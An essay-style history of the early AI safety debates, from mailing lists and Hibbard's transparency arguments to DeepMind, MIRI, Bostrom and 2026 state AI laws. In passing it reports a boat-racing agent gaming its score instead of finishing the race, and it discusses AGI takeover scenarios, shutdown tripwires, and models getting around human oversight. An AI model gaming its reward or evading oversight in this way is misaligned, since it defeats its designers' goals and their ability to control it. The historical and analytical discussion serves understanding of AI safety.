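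Hibbard expected well-meaning groups to outcompete malicious and incompetent ones. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose secrets governments have arguably been right to keep. He argued that leaders have reasons not to use a nuclear weapon, because they would destroy wealth and lose their legitimacy, while leaders with a secret superhuman AI would become more powerful by using it.

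This is a strong argument against trusting a secret project, but publishing a design allows people to run it as well as inspect it. Suppose that any group with a nearly finished design has a 5 percent chance of starting it before it is safe. If 20 groups have the design and act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

Competition could also make each group more careless. A safer arrangement would let outside experts study the design without taking a copy, though the public would then have to trust those experts.

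Hibbard still wanted openness in 2016, when he and Goertzel supported a petition for transparent AI. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) predicted that the first human-level AIs would need so much computing power that only a few institutions could build them, and that these would be hard to hide. Their owners would spend the earnings on more intelligence, so a few large AIs would shape the world. He most feared that these AIs would learn to slip persuasion into ordinary conversation. He also warned that AI's complexity could let companies gain control of their regulators.

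### War or mutual surveillance

Hugo de Garis, who led an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China, expected politics to fail altogether. In *The Artilect War*, a paper for the AGI-08 workshop, he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. "Cosmists" would want to build them, almost as a religion. "Terrans" would want to stop them for fear that the artilects would exterminate people, and "Cyborgs" would try to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains.

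In de Garis's scenario, robots become more intelligent every year until people panic. Opponents murder the heads of AI companies and burn down factories. The Terrans know that they can't win once artilects exist, so they attack first, but the Cosmists expect this and are ready. De Garis predicted billions of deaths by extrapolating from the death tolls of the Napoleonic wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million).

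The curve might suggest how deadly a great war would be, but not that this dispute would cause one. No war since 1945 has killed as many people as the Second World War. De Garis reported that his audiences split roughly evenly when he asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and he took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be. But he also wrote that most people, himself included, had mixed feelings, and such people seem unlikely to start a war. He expected the fighting in the second half of this century, so nobody can test the forecast yet.

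De Garis was due to debate Hall at an AGI-09 workshop under the title "Artilect War or Utopia?" At the same workshop, Goertzel gave a talk on whether the best path to an ethical AGI was "sousveillance", which means watching from below, as when citizens film the police. If everyone could watch everyone else, including officials and AI developers, people would not have to trust one agency or company. This would also answer Atkins's question about who could watch every programmer, but it would leave people with almost no privacy. Watching also helps only if people can recognize a dangerous project in time to stop it.

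### Owners and laws in 2026

Hibbard was right about who would own the largest systems, as a few companies now control the most capable models. His $5 billion computer looks modest today. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Researchers still have some influence over the models' values, but they work for organizations that need to earn this money back.

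Hibbard was also right that the public would react when machines began to surprise people. An AP-NORC poll of October 2026 found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but California's AI safety law did not take effect until January 2026, after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. A delay of about three years is short enough for the takeoff Hibbard expected, but too long for one that lasts two years or less.

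New York and Illinois have followed California. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe what the three states' laws require of large developers.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
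| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

These laws are much closer to Hibbard's call for transparency than to his proposal for licences and inspectors. Developers write their own safety frameworks and still choose their models' goals. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $17 billion.

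Slowing down remains largely voluntary. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its competitors did not have to do the same.

Companies also decide for themselves how open to be. OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that it had been "wrong in our original thinking about openness". The policy institute Chatham House notes that the French company Mistral, which started as an open-source laboratory in 2023, kept its Mistral Large model closed in 2024. Critics wondered whether such companies were protecting the public or their own market value. Chinese developers, by contrast, have published the weights of many of their best models.

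Anyone can run and modify such a model, so it could be misused, as Hibbard's critics feared. It brings less of the benefit Hibbard hoped for, because nobody can yet read a model's goals from its billions of numbers the way programmers can find a mistake in source code. Outsiders can at least test a published model as much as they like, which they can't do with the leading companies' unreleased models. Even METR saw Anthropic's internal data only on the company's terms.

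## How the debates shaped early AI safety

The leading AI companies now employ people to work on problems that members of the SL4 mailing list argued about twenty years ago. That doesn't prove the debates influenced this work, because other researchers could have found the same problems independently. In this section, a link is documented if the person influenced acknowledged it or a record from the time shows it. A link is probable if that person took part in the debates and later worked on the same ideas without saying where they came from. It is claimed if only other people assert it.

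### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Legg went from the mailing lists to a leading AI company. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, he was a software engineer when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took this seriously enough to start a doctorate in 2003. By then he had worked for Goertzel, and the two had popularized the term "AGI".

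That year Legg also argued with Yudkowsky on the AGI list about AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learning agent. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, supervised Legg's thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008). AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define the intelligence of any agent:

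intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes an environment, and V is the reward the agent can expect there. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but nobody can build it because it needs infinite computing power. Legg ended by asking whether the implications of superintelligent machines deserved more study.

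Wood (2009), who organised one of Legg's talks, noted in *Machine super intelligence* that the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence had given Legg a $10,000 prize. On 31 October 2009, Legg spoke to 50 people at a transhumanist meeting in London. He ended with a scenario that Wood (2009) described in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep neural networks and would understand how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then build brain-like AIs on desktop machines, and the most promising would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster. A superintelligence might then suddenly appear. Legg expected that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

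Legg was right about deep networks and about the missing theory. The sudden jump didn't happen, because companies increased their models' computing power over several generations. The talk also shows that Legg was using the Institute's ideas a year before he co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He later led its AGI safety team, and he brought up AGI and its risks in job interviews to see how applicants reacted. The debates probably made him worried in the first place, but this is uncertain because the book he credits is Kurzweil's.

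DeepMind's early funding also came through the Institute's circle. The investor Peter Thiel, who paid for the Singularity Summit, invested in DeepMind in 2010. The magazine 1843 (2019) reported that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get into the conference because he wanted one minute with Thiel. Most of the magazine's 25 sources were anonymous, and Hassabis has never explained why he wanted Thiel in particular. LittleSis, a website that tracks connections between powerful people, also reported that the two men met at the Summit.

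Hassabis hoped that a single elite team would build superintelligence safely. This resembled Yudkowsky's plan, but Hassabis's models were the Manhattan Project and the science-fiction novel *Ender's Game*. Sebastian Mallaby, in a 2026 history of DeepMind quoted in LessWrong's *Book review*, writes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd". In *My interview with Sebastian Mallaby, author of 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), Mallaby gives the simpler explanation that a single project seemed natural because in 2010 all the world's strong believers in AI could have fitted into one conference in San Francisco.

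The debates therefore contributed to the development of AI as well as to concern about it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was involved in that decision, so his account is good evidence of Yudkowsky's influence on it, though he wrote it more than seven years later.

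### Jaan Tallinn and two sceptics

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, gave the clearest acknowledgement of the debates' influence. In a telephone conversation on 10 May 2011, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited for publication, he said the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention. He put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster at 10 percent or more. He knew of two to five research groups that took safety seriously, depending on how he counted.

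Tallinn wanted the Institute to build tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AGI down if it began to behave unexpectedly. Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before anyone had a computer. He also doubted that a powerful AI had to act at all, since it could work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn answered by email that somebody could connect such an AI to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly prompted it for the next action and then carried that action out. Karnofsky thought that connecting Google Maps to a car was not easy, and that no reasonable person would be tempted to do it. AI companies have since been eager to make this kind of connection, and today's agents are language models connected to programs that carry out the models' instructions.

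Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, thought the ideas of "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" were so vague that they might not apply at all to what happened. When Tallinn compared safety research to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that the actions people associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off. Ten years later Amodei was running Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large round of investment. Tallinn had also co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which funds AI safety research. The link between the Singularity Institute and Tallinn's funding is therefore documented. Amodei's early doubts, also documented, make it harder to credit the Singularity Institute with his later concern.

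Karnofsky published his long criticism of the Institute in 2012. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he later led, gave the Institute $3.75 million in 2017.

### LessWrong and the turn to mathematics

LessWrong became a permanent site for the arguments and attracted people who had never heard of SL4. One member wrote to AI experts for an *Interview series on risks from AI* to find out how aware academics were of the subject. Legg replied in 2011 that he considered AI the number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He also warned that abstract analysis would be very shaky until people understood AGI more concretely.

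The Institute chose abstract analysis anyway. In October 2004, Yudkowsky had complained in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity* that AI researchers treated Friendly AI as "a casual afterthought" and that journal referees were unlikely to object. Three months later, in *Technical definitions of FAI*, he divided Friendly AI into four problems. The first was to define properties that an AI could provably keep however often it rewrote itself. The second was to design a self-improving AI that proves it will keep such a property. The third was to translate a human intention into such a property, and the fourth was "Intend something good."

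The second problem runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Suppose that an AI acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and that it wants to build a successor which follows the same rule. Before it builds the successor, it has to know that whatever the successor proves is true. But for any reasoning system T that includes ordinary arithmetic and any statement P, Löb showed that

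if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

A system that trusted all its own proofs would trust any proof that 1 = 2, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 1 = 2. So a consistent AI can't fully trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It can trust one that makes fewer assumptions, but then each generation is a weaker reasoner than the one before.

The Institute changed its name to MIRI in 2013, gave up the summits, and held workshops where mathematicians worked on this obstacle and related ones. It also returned to AIXI, which Legg had studied. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger set out his and Yudkowsky's objection that AIXI treats itself as separate from the world. A real AI is a physical object that its surroundings can damage and that affects them in unintended ways. AIXI's mathematics cannot represent this, even with infinite computing power.

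The link between the 2005 message and this research is documented, but the results have had little effect on how companies build AI, because language models don't prove theorems about their successors. The workshops helped the field more by bringing people into it. Paul Christiano, a LessWrong member who wrote a paper with Yudkowsky after one of them, later led OpenAI's work on alignment. MIRI has since turned mainly to policy. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, discussed an international agreement on AI on the Clearer Thinking podcast in May 2026.

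### From Chalmers and Bostrom to company policies

The philosopher David Chalmers wrote *The Singularity* (2010) after the organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit invited him to speak. He thanked Shulman and the Institute's president, Michael Vassar, for comments. He said that the subject had mostly been discussed on internet forums and in popular books, and that he wanted philosophers and scientists to take notice. Chalmers's link to the earlier debates is as well documented as Tallinn's.

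Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with three premises: people will build AI of at least human level within centuries, AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse will follow within decades after that. Each premise assumes that no disaster, ban or lack of interest gets in the way. The argument did not depend on a hard takeoff, because a reader could accept every premise and still expect the process to take a lifetime. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half, but would have been surprised to see it before 2040.

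He also connected the dispute between Waser and the Institute to an old one in philosophy. A very intelligent machine could value anything if Hume was right that reason doesn't choose our ends, but it might become moral by itself if Kant was right that reason leads to morality.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took the ideas to a much larger audience. He credited both Omohundro's work on the drives and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He also devoted a chapter to how fast a takeoff would be, and summarized it in an equation:

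rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. If the AI supplies the effort itself, this is the feedback that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about in 2008. The outcome then depends on how recalcitrance changes as the AI improves. Yudkowsky's later paper on the question, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", appears in the same volume as his debate with Hanson.

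Some of the vocabulary from these debates now appears in AI companies' safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a category for AI self-improvement, whose highest level is a model "capable of recursively self-improving". Google DeepMind's framework of the same year covers "instrumental reasoning", which includes a model's ability to get around human oversight. Neither policy attributes these terms to the mailing lists, but they probably came from there through Bostrom and the researchers who read him.

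The term "singularity" has also come back into use. In *Import AI 477*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that the world is in the early stages of one (Clark, 2026). He was introducing "Inside the Event Horizon", a lecture he had given at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok in October 2026. Yudkowsky had used the image of an event horizon for Vinge's version of the idea.

### From the AAAI panel to Stanford

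The academics took another route, a long-term study of AI. Horvitz (2014) explains in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the study grew out of the AAAI panel he convened in 2008. He felt that one meeting could not deal with everything the panel had raised, so in early 2014 he proposed a programme that would last a century. Stanford University accepted the proposal that June. A standing committee would appoint a panel every five years to report on AI's effects on people and society.

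Loss of control was one of 18 topics Horvitz listed, along with privacy, law, jobs, warfare and crime. He thought delays in using AI, in hospitals for example, would probably continue to do more harm than the dangers some people feared. But he also wanted research on how a dangerous superintelligence could arise and what would make one less likely. He argued that even if the fears were unfounded, a study could calm them by showing why. The first report, in 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity.

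Horvitz himself documents how the panel led to the study. The evidence that SL4 influenced the panel is much weaker, because the panel's chairs named neither Yudkowsky nor Omohundro.

Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides published by the Future of Life Institute, that the panel saw no great urgency. Its members felt that the warnings, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers thought differently, mainly, according to Selman, because machine perception had finally begun to work. Researchers had spent decades on programs that could plan and reason if given a description of the world. Stanley, the car with which Thrun's team won its race in 2005, had in Selman's words driven around "blind". Once machines could see and hear, all the older planning and reasoning methods became more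 useful.

Selman attributes his colleagues' concern to recent progress in machine learning, not to anybody's arguments. He credits that progress to neural networks, more computing power and more data, and says few researchers had expected it. But the earlier debates had provided some of the terms he used and a place to discuss them. His title asks whether an intelligence explosion is science or fiction, and he recommends "Friendly AI by design", an idea he attributes to Russell. He was speaking to an organisation that Tallinn had helped to found.

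### What the debates left out

The Institute paid little attention to the kind of AI that people later built. This was a choice, since others in the debates had taken learning seriously. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard pointed out that reinforcement learning separates an AI's motives from its means of pursuing them, a separation Yudkowsky also made. He added that Legg and Hutter used reinforcement learning as their framework too. The Institute, by then called MIRI, added a machine learning programme only in 2016.

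Experiments also came late. The best-known early one is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), whose six authors include Christiano, Legg and Amodei. They used a simulated robot to test the kind of reward model that AI companies later used to train chatbots. People spent less than an hour comparing about 900 pairs of short clips, and from those comparisons the robot learned to do backflips without a written definition of a backflip.

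In 2005, researchers could have run a simpler version of this experiment, with a program moving around a grid, but it would have taught them little about large networks. Large networks could not learn to play video games from the screen until 2013, so the debaters' preference for theory delayed the experiment by perhaps four years. That preference may have done more harm in another way, because few of the debaters had the skills to do such work when it became possible.

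Present harms received even less attention. Hibbard was an exception in 2003, when he wrote about who would own AI. By 2017, the articles he listed on *The Reductionist Apocalypse* as describing what he feared most from AI were about political propaganda. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had a similar fear, and neither man's fear depends on a machine that improves itself. When Bostrom asked Hinton whether AI would be a force for good, he answered that political systems would "use it to terrorize people" (*The Infinity Man*, 2026).

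### Transhumanism and the critics

LessWrong's members began writing histories of the subject early. Some readers objected to one that described Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky in the tone of a school textbook, as if they were already great historical figures. Critics say instead that a small movement with odd beliefs persuaded rich people to share them.

A sympathetic but unconvinced reader summarized the views of Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, in the comments on *The Superlative Summary* (2007). According to the summary, Carrico saw believers in the singularity as a religious cult that promised superhuman beings and an escape from the body, and he blamed the Extropians for the libertarian dogmatism around them. Another commenter recalled that a member of the SL4 mailing list had once scolded himself for nearly destroying the world over Christmas by trying to write an AI, and that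 nobody on the list had found this outrageous. The reader who had summarized Carrico agreed that the chance of such an attempt destroying the world was close to zero. But he thought the Institute could still be useful if it attracted people more capable than its founders, and he considered endowing university chairs in machine ethics as an alternative.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, traces the pursuit of AGI through transhumanism to early twentieth-century eugenics. The link to transhumanism is well documented. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson met on the Extropians list, Legg gave his warning at a transhumanist meeting, and *New Q&A by Nick Bostrom* records Bostrom answering questions about AI from the Oxford Transhumanists in 2011. The link to eugenics explains these debates much less well. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism",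 was a eugenicist, but Good based his argument on the design of machines, and Omohundro based his on the economics of rational agents.

An argument's origins can help explain which questions people asked, though they can't show whether the argument is correct. A group that hoped to live forever was unusually interested in the distant future, and was less likely to ask who would lose a job or a loan because of a program already in use.

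A newer criticism is about consent. *Demis Hassabis and The Infinity Machine* (2026) describes DeepMind's history as one of "exemption", in which a few scientists set the pace for everybody else without asking. The same complaint applies to the Institute's original plan for one careful project to decide the future, as Hibbard had argued in 2003.

### Would machine learning have produced the field anyway?

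Selman's account suggests that it would, as does the experience of Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning. According to TIME, both had thought Legg's forecast of human-level AI by 2028 pretty crazy, and both abruptly changed their minds in 2023. Capable chatbots were new then, though the arguments had been available for twenty years.

Researchers would also have run into some of the problems by accident, even if they had never read SL4. In 2016 Clark and Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. Its reward was the game's score, so it ignored the race and circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while it crashed into other boats and caught fire. On average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

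Research on biased algorithms offers a rough comparison, since it developed without help from the mailing lists. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for classifying faces in photographs as male or female. The worst program misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. As with the boat, the fault was in a system that already existed. Progress in machine learning seems to lead researchers to study the failures that people can see. It is less clear that, without the mailing lists, many researchers would have studied whether an AI might resist shutdown before any AI was able to.

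AI safety would probably have arisen as a field without the debates, but some years later and with less interest in loss of control. Tallinn counted only two to five groups in the field in 2011, and he had learned of the problem from one of them. If researchers had become concerned only once machines could see, they would have started around 2013. Waiting for ChatGPT would have delayed them another decade, by which time the companies were already racing one another.

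Even that head start is uncertain, because the same circle may also have sped up AI development. If, for example, the debates started safety research eight years early but also brought powerful AI three years closer by helping DeepMind and OpenAI get started, the researchers would have gained only five years. Nobody knows the real numbers, and DeepMind might have found another investor if Hassabis had never spoken with Thiel.
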